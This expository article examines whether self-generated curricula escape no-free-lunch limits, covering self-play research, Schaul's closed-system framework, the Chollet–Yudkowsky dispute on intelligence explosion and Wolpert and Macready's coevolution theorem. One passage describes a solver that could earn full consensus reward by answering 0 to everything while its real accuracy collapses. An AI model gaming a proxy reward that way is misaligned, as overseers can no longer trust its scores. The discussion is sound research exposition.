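# Fixed task distributions and learners that generate their own curricula and goals

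## What a task distribution is and which parts of it a learner can change

A machine-learning program gets better at a job by working through examples of it. Usually a person assembles the examples beforehand, such as labelled photographs or mathematics problems with their answers. These examples represent a larger population of cases that the program will meet later. Theorists describe that population with a probability distribution, which assigns every possible case a chance of turning up. Much of learning theory is about how well a program can do on a fixed distribution.

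Some programs produce their own examples to practise on. A chess program can play against copies of itself, and a language model can write mathematics exercises and then attempt them. The examples change as the program improves, and in a few designs the program also picks its own goals. This bears on the old question of whether a program could keep improving itself without limit. Several arguments against unlimited self-improvement assume that the distribution of tasks never changes. They include arguments based on the no-free-lunch theorems, under which all search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. The question is whether a curriculum that the learner makes for itself escapes the limits proved for fixed distributions, or only changes what people call improvement.

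Letting a learner influence what it trains on is about as old as machine learning. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported a program that learned to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, starting from the rules, a sense of direction and a list of board features with unknown weights. It trained by what is now called self-play. One copy of the program adjusted its weights during a game while the other kept its weights fixed, and when the adjusting copy won, it became the new opponent. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, rewarded a controller for seeking situations where its predictions of the world were likely to improve. Rewarding it for prediction errors, an earlier idea of his, would have drawn it toward pure noise, where the errors never go away. In an artificial world of 100 states, the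 prediction error fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. *Learning to Execute* (2014) used a hand-made order of difficulty to bring a neural network to 99% accuracy on adding nine-digit numbers, and Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, had a second program choose the order. Language models now write the exercises as well. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) had them write exercises for producing code that a formal verifier can check, and *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the model that writes the problems when they push the solver in the same direction as a fixed outside set of reference problems would.

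### A program that learns arithmetic

Suppose a program is learning arithmetic. A *task* is a problem together with a rule that determines whether, or how well, a learner has solved it. For example, the problem might be "347 × 26", with a rule that gives one point for 9,022 and nothing for any other answer. Whatever applies the rule is the *verifier*, which might be a pocket calculator, a teacher with an answer key or something much less reliable. The *training distribution* gives the probability of each task in practice, and the *curriculum* is the order and mixture of tasks throughout training. The *evaluation distribution* gives the probability of each task in testing, and it can differ from the training distribution.

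The *objective* is the quantity that counts as doing well. Most often it is an average score:

J = Σ P(x) · r(x)

Here x is a task, P(x) is its probability, and r(x) is the program's expected score on it. J is the quantity that training increases when P is the training distribution, and the evaluation score when P is the evaluation distribution.

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues built nearly this program in *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025). They had a small language model, with three billion parameters, play two roles. As *proposer*, it wrote an arithmetic problem in response to a short prompt asking for numbers of up to three digits. As *solver*, it answered that problem four times. Training used no answer key, so the verifier was a vote among the four answers. An answer earned 1 if it matched the most common one, and 0 otherwise. The proposer earned 1 when the answers partly agreed,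 and 0 when all four agreed (too easy) or all four differed (too hard). Reinforcement learning then made the rewarded outputs more likely.

The proposer began with problems such as 563 + 247 − 189, and by step 20 it was writing ones such as 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The exam was always the same 4,096 three-digit multiplications, and accuracy on it rose from 79.1% to 94.8%. Better formatting explains little of this gain, since a control run that rewarded only correct formatting reached 82.6%. It is less clear how much the harder exercises contributed, because accuracy still reached 93.4% when the researchers never trained the proposer role, and the 1.4-point difference is within the variation between runs. They also reported the best exam score reached within 100 training steps, which slightly inflates the results for every trained version.

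### Four meanings of "changing the distribution"

People say that a program of this sort changes its own distribution. The phrase covers four different events, and an argument about limits may hold for one of them but not another.

The learner may change what it practises. The survey *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (2020) uses the term "automatic curriculum learning" only for mechanisms that deliberately fit the training data to the learner's abilities. It excludes the drift that happens anyway when a learner's behaviour affects what it sees next. Matiisen and colleagues varied the practice tasks but kept the test fixed. While a network practised addition, their "teacher" program decided how often numbers of each length came up. It favoured the lengths on which scores were changing fastest, whether up or down, so that half-forgotten material came back. The scores came from a separate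 set with an equal share of every length, and that mix stayed the same as practice moved from short numbers to long ones. On nine-digit sums, the best versions of the teacher beat both an even mixture and the best hand-made order, though an even mixture did almost as well when the two numbers could differ in length. The choice of practice mattered far more in the video game Minecraft, where a learner that trained only on the final maze made no progress, while one that worked up to it through simpler rooms learned to solve it.

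Practice that differs from the exam can also do harm. Arithmetic is mostly safe, because seven times eight is 56 however often the question comes up. But suppose the print is smudged and the program has to guess whether a digit is a 1 or a 7. The best guess depends on how common ones and sevens are in the exam, and a curriculum with too many sevens teaches the wrong frequencies. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) named this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Drawing the uncertain quantities from their true distribution fixes the problem but defeats the purpose of the curriculum. Their method keeps the skewed practice and corrects the training objective so that the learner still optimizes for the true distribution.

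A learner that can change its test can raise its score without improving. A program that gets 98% of short additions and 20% of long multiplications right scores 59% on an exam with equal numbers of each. If it sets its own exam, with nine additions for every multiplication, it scores 90.2%. Designers can still have good reasons to give up a single fixed exam, because they often do not know what a learner will face. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, separates curriculum methods that aim at a known target distribution from *unsupervised environment design*, in which the designer specifies only a space of possible tasks and wants a learner that copes anywhere in it. Researchers then test the learner on a range of *held-out tasks*, which they kept out of training.

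A learner's objective can change while its tasks stay the same. Jiang gives the example of an ice cream vendor who must order stock before knowing the weather. If cold, warm and hot days are equally likely, a medium order earns the most on average, $400 against $383 for a large one. But with the same weather and takings, the vendor may instead want to minimize her worst *regret*, the gap between the best achievable result and the result she got. The large order is then better, because its largest regret is $200, compared with $250 for the medium order. An arithmetic program would make this kind of change if it switched from counting correct answers to counting fast ones. It is disputed whether a learner improves by picking its own objective. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) guards against one form of this problem by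 requiring whoever judges a system to set the measure in advance, without knowledge of the system.

Lastly, a learner may receive new information from outside. This often coincides with a change in practice, so the two are easy to confuse. *CompassPlay* computes how a candidate exercise would adjust the solver's parameters and compares this with the adjustment that training on reference problems would produce. In its coding experiments, the proposer never sees those problems in its prompt, but their worked solutions still shape its reward. The teacher program of Matiisen and colleagues was rewarded when scores on the validation set rose, so it also received information about that set during training. We therefore cannot credit either result to the reordering of practice alone.

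The arithmetic run of Chen and colleagues shows that a learner can change its own practice exercises. The exercises grew longer and mixed more operations, with no input from a person or answer key after the opening request. The 4,096 multiplications and the two reward formulas stayed the same.

### Self-modification and self-improvement

Whether that program improved itself depends on who measures its performance. The most widely used vocabulary for this question comes from *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024), a position paper by a researcher at Google DeepMind. The paper defines a *closed system* as one that has no inputs or outputs once it is running. The system contains an *agent*, which has its own inputs and outputs and can be evaluated unambiguously. An *observer* outside the system assesses the agent's performance, either by watching it or by testing a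 copy. If performance keeps rising, the system and observer together form an improvement process. The process is *self-improvement* if the agent's outputs also influence what it learns from later.

If the arithmetic program is in such a box with its exercises and its vote, the researchers who hold the 4,096 multiplications are the observer. Because the box is closed, their marks cannot reach the program, so it has to learn from a proxy, something inside the box that stands in for their judgement.

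A closed system may still contain an independent verifier, such as a calculator or the proof checker in Schaul's mathematical illustration. The arithmetic program runs in a *closed training loop*, a narrower arrangement with no independent verifier, in which all the data and feedback come from the model's own state and random numbers. Some of the impossibility arguments apply only to closed training loops.

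Schaul holds that an agent in a closed system can master any capability the observer wants if its feedback is informative and aligned with the observer, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity and computing power. He argues for these conditions but does not prove them formally. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, describe them as the field's implicit design checklist.

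Feedback matters most. Without it, in Schaul's words, the process is "merely one of self-modification". Training changes the program's parameters at every step, whatever the signal, but the changes are improvements only if the feedback roughly matches the observer's judgement of what is better or worse. Schaul points out that reinforcement learning can use feedback to correct behaviour but cannot correct the feedback itself. If the arithmetic solver drifts into answering 0 to everything, for example, all four answers agree and the vote gives the full reward every time, while the exam score falls to almost nothing.

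Chen and colleagues saw nothing so drastic, but they acknowledge that if the model keeps converging on the same wrong answer, only outside guidance can correct it. One of their printed samples shows how this could begin. Given 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, the solver calculates the division as about 3.69, drops the fractional part and answers 235, when the correct value is about 235.69. If most of the four attempts do the same, the vote rewards the wrong answer.

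Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a small network on two million correct additions of numbers with up to ten digits. In each later round, the network answered 50,000 problems one digit longer than before and then trained on its own answers. Within a few rounds, training on its own errors led to more errors, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers then added a crude form of feedback, a filter that discarded any answer noticeably shorter than the longest in its batch, because wrong answers tended to be short. With the filter, accuracy stayed above 98% for numbers of up to 70 digits. When the network wrote numbers backwards, units first, it needed no filter and went from 16 digits to about 100, since each step of the sum then depends on only a few digits. The researchers supplied no correct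 answers after the first stage in any of these runs. But they based the filter on a pattern they had noticed in the errors, and they also set the pace of one digit per round.

Good feedback does not guarantee that a learner ever tries the behaviour worth rewarding, so Schaul requires coverage separately. The agent has to keep practising in every area the observer cares about, usually without seeing the tasks it will be tested on. If a proposer writes only addition problems, even a perfect verifier will never have a multiplication problem to check. Chen and colleagues found a mild version of this problem when they had the model write 6,400 exercises before training began, with instructions to vary the difficulty. Those exercises were less diverse than the ones it wrote one at a time during training, and the solver learned less from them. They also had to revise their prompts by hand to keep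 the problems usable, so part of the coverage came from people at set-up.

Schaul sets scale aside as a practical matter that growing computing power may settle. Scale is harder to set aside when a model verifies its own answers, because a small model then gives poor feedback as well as poor answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports on a model with four billion parameters and logic puzzles in which some people always lie and the rest always tell the truth. By training on its own signals, the model got better at puzzles with two or three people, but it could not progress to puzzles with six to eight people without the true answers. Models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with true answers. This threshold is not general, since other groups have seen gains in models as small as 1.5 billion parameters,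 and it probably depends on the subject and the model family.

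## The no-free-lunch theorems as an argument against general self-improvement

The arithmetic and puzzle programs got better at particular exams, but people who imagine a machine that improves itself without limit usually mean one that gets better at solving problems in general. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that one precise version of this, improvement averaged over all possible problems, is impossible. Sceptics have since cited the theorem against general machine intelligence, and a learner that writes its own exercises does not get around it. How much the theorem matters for real programs depends on whether anyone should care about that average.

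### The search theorem

The theorem concerns a search among finitely many points, such as all the routes through 20 cities. A function f gives each point a value from a finite list. The function is unknown at the start, and the search reveals its value at one point at a time. Here, an *algorithm* is any rule that takes the points and values seen so far and returns a point not yet visited. If X is the set of points and Y the set of possible values, there are |Y|^|X| possible functions.

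Let d be the list of values that an algorithm has seen after visiting m different points. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any list d,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

The sum runs over every function from X to Y, with equal weight. For algorithms that make no random choices, a₁ and a₂ therefore produce any given list of values on exactly the same number of functions. Any score that depends only on the list, such as the highest value found, has the same average for both. A program that moves toward higher values does no better on average than one that moves toward lower values, and neither does better than picking points at random.

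Wolpert and Macready count only visits to new points, so revisiting old ones doesn't affect an algorithm's measured performance. They judge performance from the observed values alone and ignore computing time. Their theorem also covers algorithms that make random choices, but not methods such as branch and bound, which evaluate the cost of partial solutions.

A small case shows the theorem at work. Three boxes, A, B and C, each hold a 0 or a 1. A program may open two boxes, and its score is the higher of the two numbers. The "fixed" algorithm always opens A and then B. The "adaptive" algorithm opens B, then goes to A if it found a 1 and to C if it found a 0. There are eight ways to fill the boxes:

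| Contents of A, B, C | Fixed algorithm sees | Score | Adaptive algorithm sees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Both algorithms score 6 out of 8. The adaptive one wins when only C holds a 1, and the fixed one wins when only A does. Each of the four possible pairs of values turns up twice for each algorithm, as the theorem requires.

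The proof is by induction on the number of points visited. Among the functions that agree with what an algorithm has seen so far, half have a 0 in any given unopened box and half have a 1, so it makes no difference which box the algorithm opens next. In the example, one look cuts the eight functions to four, and a second cuts them to two. In general, |Y|^(|X|−m) functions remain after m looks, whatever the algorithm. Past values carry no information about future ones, because the uniform average includes every possible continuation equally often.

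### Two versions for learning

A program that learns from labelled examples has to predict labels it has not seen, rather than search for a best point. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe two theorems about such programs that people often confuse. In the mid-1990s, Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved a counterpart of the search theorem: averaged over all possible ways of labelling a set of cases "yes" or "no", every learner gets 50% of the unseen cases right.

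The other version, from a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, concerns individual tasks rather than an average over problems. For every learner, there is some task on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly. This follows from a counting argument. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely cases and the learner sees the labels of 500. If coin tosses decided all the labels, the learner would get half of the other 500 wrong on average, which is a quarter of the total. So there must be at least one labelling on which the learner's average error is at least a quarter. A learner that always output that labelling would make no errors on it.

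The textbook theorem says that every learner fails on some task. It still allows one learner to beat its rivals on nearly every task, so a program could improve enormously without contradicting it. An argument against general self-improvement has to use the version that averages performance uniformly over all tasks.

### Closure under permutation

Wolpert and Macready note that their result also holds when the average covers only the different ways of distributing a single set of values among the points. In the box example, the three arrangements with exactly one 1 can be averaged in this way, and each algorithm finds the 1 in two of the three.

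The exact condition is *closure under permutation*, which means that shuffling the values of any function in the set among the points always gives a function in the set. All algorithms perform equally well on average over such a set because the search is like turning over cards from a well-shuffled deck, where no way of choosing the next card makes an ace more likely.

If a set of functions is not closed under rearrangement, some algorithms perform differently on it. Suppose the set contains a function but lacks one of its rearrangements. One algorithm opens all the boxes from left to right, so the lists it sees are the functions in the set. Another opens them in the order that turns the function into its missing rearrangement, so it sees a list that the first algorithm never sees. The two algorithms then have different average results on a score that rewards only this list. That score may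 be odd, and the algorithms may still tie on more natural measures. If the functions are not equally likely, all algorithms tie on every score exactly when each function has the same probability as each of its rearrangements.

Few sets meet this condition. Of the 255 non-empty sets of functions on the three boxes, only 15 are closed. With ten boxes, 2,047 of the more than 10^308 sets are closed. Some algorithm will therefore almost always do better than another, on some measure, over an arbitrarily picked set of problems.

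Even if the real distribution of problems is uneven, someone still has to know which algorithm it favours. Wolpert and Macready stress that structure justifies a choice of algorithm only when the designer knows the structure and builds it in. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) makes this precise with a theorem that averages over all probability distributions on functions, rather than over the functions themselves. Most of these distributions are far from uniform, but all algorithms still perform equally well on average. Knowing that the real distribution is uneven, without knowing how, therefore gives no reason to choose one algorithm over another.

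### Why a self-made curriculum does not change the average

Under the uniform average, a program that trains itself has no advantage over a fixed search rule. Wolpert's discussion of scientists suggests why. He imagines a scientist who chooses among several favourite learning methods by cross-validation, which means testing each method on data held back from its training. The scientist's whole procedure still turns data into predictions, so it is itself a learning algorithm and the theorem covers it. A scientist who always picks the method with the worst test result does equally well on the uniform average.

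The same step applies to a curriculum. Let h be the record of points and values of the target function that a program has seen, and let s be its random seed. The program invents practice tasks C(s, h), trains on them to get new parameters θ = T(C(s, h)), and uses these to choose the next point, x = π(θ, h). Substituting one formula into the next gives

x = π(T(C(s, h)), h) = a(s, h)

For any given seed, the program *a* is an algorithm in Wolpert and Macready's sense, a rule that takes the record so far and returns a new point. Its performance, averaged uniformly over all objective functions, therefore equals that of every other algorithm, and averaging over seeds does not change this. The result holds however many tasks the program invents, however reliably it checks its answers to them, and however long its proposer and solver have trained each other.

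The derivation assumes that practice adds no information about the target function beyond the record h. If the program queries the target while practising, those queries count toward m. A proposer whose reward depends on reference problems, as in *CompassPlay*, may be querying the target indirectly.

Suppose the three-box program starts with the adaptive algorithm. It invents exercises in which the numbers never rise from left to right: 000, 100, 110 and 111. Practising on them teaches it the fixed algorithm, which opens A and then B. Its score on those four arrangements rises from 2 to 3, but its score on the other four falls from 4 to 3, so the total stays at 6. Exercises in which the numbers never fall would have taught it to start with C instead. Whether either habit is an improvement depends on how the boxes are filled in the test.

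Wolpert expresses this dependence as an inner product:

P(φ | a, m) = Σ_f P(f) · D_a(f)

Here P(f) is the probability of meeting function f, and D_a(f) is the probability that algorithm a reaches performance φ on f after m looks. The expression has the same form as the average score J that defined an objective in the arithmetic example. Training changes D_a but not P(f), which is part of the evaluation. Wolpert and Macready represent P and each algorithm as vectors. All the algorithms' vectors make the same angle with the diagonal, which represents the uniform distribution. Training can rotate an algorithm's vector around the diagonal, toward P or away from it. If P lies along the diagonal, this rotation doesn't change the algorithm's overall probability of reaching φ.

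A learner can therefore avoid the theorem's limit only if the evaluation distribution is non-uniform and the learner fits it. A self-generated curriculum can produce that fit, but only if the procedure for generating exercises already produces ones that resemble the test, or if the learner receives information about the test during training.

Changing the target during the search does not help on average either. Wolpert and Macready prove a second theorem for functions that change at every step. It shows that all algorithms perform equally well, apart from the first point they visit, when averaged over every way of changing that never turns two different functions into the same one. Algorithms can perform differently when the pattern of change is known. For example, if all the values shift one place to the right at each step, an algorithm that also moves one place to the right keeps getting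 the same value, while one that moves left gets new ones.

Some improvements do not change the uniform average. A program that learns to reach the same answers in a tenth of the time keeps the same score, because the score does not include computing time. One algorithm can also beat another by a wide margin on one function and lose to it narrowly on many. Wolpert and Macready construct such a pair with only three points and three values. A designer who cares about worst cases may therefore have reason to prefer one of them even though their averages are equal. Wolpert and Macready later found that the theorem fails for some forms of self-play.

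### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against the idea of an *intelligence explosion*. In this hypothesis, an AI system slightly better than people at solving problems designs a better system, which designs a still better one, and so on until AI far surpasses human abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the term "seed AI" for the first such system, answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

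Chollet argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because no problem-solving algorithm beats chance across all possible problems. In his view, intelligence makes sense only relative to a particular problem. For example, he says Go programs are specialized in playing Go, octopuses in being octopuses, and humans in being human. He doubts that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and says that children who grow up in the wild never fully acquire language. He concludes that nobody can make a mind arbitrarily intelligent in isolation from its body and surroundings.

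The theorem does little to support this conclusion. A program that redesigns itself only needs to get better at designing programs that work in this world, not to beat chance on every possible function. Human engineers also average no better than chance over all possible functions, yet they have improved software for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial, since it only means that nothing outperforms brute-force search on random instances, and he objected to drawing any useful conclusion about AI from it.

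Yudkowsky's reply is more constructive. He grants the theorem and asks whether some methods are still more general than others in a world with patterns, using rules for predicting coin tosses. One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is perfect for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession starts with no opinion about the bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

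(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and at about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. After a couple of hundred tosses, it nearly matches the specialist on the specialist's own coin, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person can also notice that heads and tails are alternating, a pattern Laplace's rule cannot represent. The extreme case is *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method that no real computer can run. It considers every computable sequence and gives more weight to those that short programs can produce.

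Laplace's rule does slightly worse on a fair coin than always answering 50–50, because it is general enough to learn from biased coins too. A predictor that treats all sequences as equally likely avoids this loss, but it still answers 50–50 after a thousand heads in a row. Yudkowsky concludes that generality comes in degrees once one stops averaging over worlds without patterns. For example, people can walk on the Moon, where evolution never tested them, because the same physics holds there.

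This answers the inference from the theorem, but it does not settle whether self-improvement would be fast or how far it could go. Yudkowsky says he is judging only Chollet's arguments. He also observes that human civilization taught itself by a sort of self-play and did not learn from aliens. But people were running experiments on nature throughout, and a closed training loop has nothing comparable.

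The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, responds to a different part of Chollet's essay and never mentions the theorem. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains one person's influence on history. He disagrees about the pace of science, which he thinks has been accelerating because scientists use their results to get more results. Quantum physics helped people build computers, for example, and computer simulations now help physicists. He also argues that a simulated population of ordinary people, if it were large and fast enough, would speed up discovery. This claim is about the actual world, so the theorem's uniform average has no bearing on it.

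### LeCun, Hassabis and "general" intelligence

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the argument to people. He said on a podcast that human generality is an illusion, and that people seem general to themselves because the only problems they consider are those they can conceive of. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he said there were many mathematical arguments for this and called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". His favourite example was chess, which people play poorly because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

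Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he conceded the theorem's practical implication that any finite system has to specialize to some degree around the distribution it is learning. He defended generality by arguing that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealized computers that can run any program, and so can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

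Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the dispute in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They respond that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right that computability in principle is little guide to performance in practice, since a machine that could learn anything given unlimited time may learn almost nothing in a year.

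Goldfeder and colleagues' use of the no-free-lunch theorem is weaker. They restate it as a point about budgets, arguing that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a specialist will beat it. Wolpert and Macready proved a different result, which applies even to three boxes and eight functions and would still hold with unlimited energy. The budget argument works only if effort spent on one task does little for the others. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete. How much the tasks that people care about have in common is an empirical question. They cite AlphaFold, which was built to predict protein shapes, as a success for specialization. Goldblum and colleagues point out that one type of neural network, the transformer, has taken over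 many jobs that used to need separately designed systems.

Goldfeder and colleagues do not oppose self-improvement either. They want researchers to aim for systems that quickly learn to exceed people at any human task and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure progress by how fast a system learns a new skill, and they list self-play among the ways to surpass human performance without imitation. Limiting the goal to useful tasks replaces the theorem's uniform distribution over tasks with a non-uniform one. They do not define "useful", although under the theorem, the definition determines which learner is best.

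### Whether structure in real problems is enough

Yudkowsky's answer relies on the world having patterns that a learner can exploit. Goldblum and colleagues quantify such patterns with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces given data. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. Such strings are rare. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of the strings of a given length can be shortened by k bits or more, so fewer than one in a million can be shortened by even 22 bits. A uniform average over all data sets is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. Goldblum and colleagues use this to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are random and there are enough of them, then with high probability no classifier of limited size fits them noticeably better than guessing.

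The same reasoning can be used in reverse to test whether the labels in real data look random. A classifier that assigns probabilities to labels can compress them, because likely labels get short codes. Suppose a data set has a million yes-or-no labels, and a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 90% each time and is right 90% of the time. The labels then take about 469,000 bits. If describing the model takes another 200,000, the total is 669,000 bits instead of a million, and the chance that coin tosses would produce labels so compressible is below one in 2^330,000. Goldblum and colleagues did this kind of calculation with trained networks on standard image data sets and a range of tabular ones. They compressed the labels of the image sets, and of most of the tabular sets, far below the size expected of random labels.

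They also found that the patterns overlap between fields. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into the shape of images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still generalized, and a mathematical guarantee based on their low complexity accounted for most of their performance. The simplest guarantee of this type has the form

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

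K is the length in bits of a self-contained description of the learned rule, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a rule of 10,000 bits, a million examples and a δ of 1%, the true error exceeds the training error by at most about 6 percentage points. The formula does not require the world to be simple. On random labels, though, no short rule achieves a low training error, so the guarantee holds but is useless. The formula does require the test cases to come from the same distribution as the training examples, and a learner that writes its own exercises can easily break that condition.

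Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter argued against the no-free-lunch theorems from the *universal prior*, the weighting toward short programs that Solomonoff induction uses. Wolpert responds that they assume a particular distribution over problems and then show that some algorithms do better under it, as the theorems would lead anyone to expect. A preference for simplicity is an assumption like any other, and it depends on the programming language used to measure program length, although the choice of language matters little for large data sets.

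The compression results still depend on the assumption, because they show only that data sets people have already collected are compressible. Anyone who expects the next one to be compressible too is relying on past patterns to continue. Wolpert illustrates the problem with two professors who design search algorithms, where Professor Smith's have beaten Professor Jones's most of the time so far. Averaged over all possible worlds, betting that the ranking will now reverse does as well as betting that it will last. This is a mathematical form of David Hume's problem of induction, which no amount of data can solve.

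The no-free-lunch objection applies equally to every scientist and engineer. Wolpert himself finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer the method with the worst test results, and he remarks that nobody disputes the assumption behind testing on new data. A critic who accepts that assumption when trusting physics or medicine cannot reject it just because the learner is a machine that trains itself. The argument then only requires anyone who predicts improvement to state which problems the improvement will cover and why the learner should suit them.

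For a learner cut off from outside data, part of the answer lies in its design. Goldblum and colleagues found that language models are biased toward simple sequences even before training, when their weights are random, so such a learner starts with a bias that its builders chose, knowingly or not. Its builders can strengthen the bias by training it on the output of short random programs, and one later experiment compares a fixed source of this kind with one that adapts to the learner. This output contains no facts about the eventual test, but training on it helps to the extent that the test has the kind of regularity short programs produce.

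## Wolpert and Macready's theorem on self-play

In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), Wolpert and Macready showed that their 1997 theorem fails for one kind of self-play. In that kind, some ways of training a game player do better than others even on a uniform average over every possible game. They call such a difference a *free lunch*. Self-play is one case of what they call *coevolution*, a search in which several players or species adapt to one another.

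### How a champion earns its score

The player has a finite list of moves, and the opponent has a finite list of replies. A "move" can be as large as a complete plan for a game of checkers. A payoff function f(x, y) gives the player's reward when move x meets reply y. During training, the program picks both sides of each game, plays m different pairs and sees the payoff of each. It then names one move as its *champion*. The champion meets an antagonist who knows every payoff and gives the most damaging reply, so its score is the worst-case value of the move:

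g(x) = min_y f(x, y)

A training method therefore consists of a search rule, which determines the next pair to play, and a choosing rule, which selects the champion from the record of games.

The original theorem covers only scores that depend on the record alone. A champion's score also depends on replies that the program never tried, so the proof fails there. Any given list of payoffs still occurs equally often under every search rule, but the lists come from different games under different rules, and some games are more informative than others about a champion's worst reply.

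Problems like this also occur outside games. Popovici's *Bridging Supervised Learning and Test-Based Co-optimization* (2017) describes engineers placing a few shut-off valves in a network of water pipes. The quality of a layout depends on how it performs under every likely pattern of damage, but each simulation tests one layout against one pattern.

### The sixteen payoff functions

Wolpert and Macready illustrate the result with two moves, two replies to each and payoffs of either 1/2 or 1. Four payoffs with two possible values make 16 functions. A move has a worst-case value of 1 only if both replies to it pay 1, which happens on a quarter of the functions. The worst-case values are therefore unevenly spread:

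| Value of move 1 | Value of move 2 | Share of functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 9/16 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/16 |

Suppose the program plays two training games, trying the second reply to each move. Move 1 gives a payoff of 1/2 and move 2 gives 1. Four of the 16 functions fit this record. Move 1's worst payoff is 1/2 on all four, because it cannot be higher than a payoff already seen. Move 2's worst payoff is 1 on the two functions where its untried reply also gives 1, and 1/2 on the other two, so it averages 3/4. A sensible choosing rule therefore makes move 2 the champion.

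Wolpert and Macready's proof compares this rule with one that always picks the move with the lowest expected value. After the same two training games, the first rule averages 11/16 over all 16 functions and the second averages 9/16. A program that picks a move at random without training averages 10/16.

Wolpert and Macready attribute the free lunch to the uneven spread of worst-case values, since a uniform average over payoff functions is not a uniform average over those values. The free lunch also requires training games that reveal only part of what a move is worth. The two middle rows of the table have equal shares, so swapping the moves changes nothing. If one look at a move revealed its worst-case value, the order of looking would therefore make no difference on average, just as in the original theorem. *Conservation of Information in Coevolutionary Searches* (Ewert and Marks, 2017)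 proves this for tables of any size. The paper appeared in a journal associated with the intelligent-design movement, but its symmetry argument is easy to check.

### Testing one move fully or every move once

Beating a rule that deliberately picks the worst move is a small achievement. Service (2008) observes in *Co-optimization*, a master's thesis on this family of problems, that comparing different choosing rules will always turn up a free lunch. For example, two programs may both have seen every payoff, and one may still pick a bad move. It is more useful to fix a sensible choosing rule and vary the training games, which amounts to comparing two curricula.

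Wolpert and Macready do this for a game with n moves, n replies to each move and n training games. The "deep" search rule tries every reply to move 1 and ignores the other moves. The "broad" rule tries one reply to each move. Under either rule, the program then picks the move with the highest expected worst-case value.

The deep rule averages 11.5/16 over the 16 functions, and the broad rule averages 11/16. If the program finds that move 1 is worth 1, it keeps that move, and otherwise it takes move 2, so it always ends up with the better move.

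For larger games, Wolpert and Macready let the payoffs vary continuously between 0 and 1. An untested move then has an average worst-case value of 1/(n + 1). The average scores of the two rules are

deep: (1/(n + 1)) · [1 + (n/(n + 1))^(n+1)]

broad: 1/n − (n − 1)! n! / (2n)!

The table compares them with no training at all and with complete knowledge of the n² payoffs.

| n | No training | Broad rule | Deep rule | All payoffs known |
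|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.432 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.317 | 0.329 | 0.421 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.123 | 0.248 |
| 30 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.044 | 0.124 |

The broad rule does poorly in large games because one good result tells the program little about a move's worst reply. If u replies to a move remain untried and the lowest payoff so far is r, its expected worst-case value is

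(1 − (1 − r)^(u+1)) / (u + 1)

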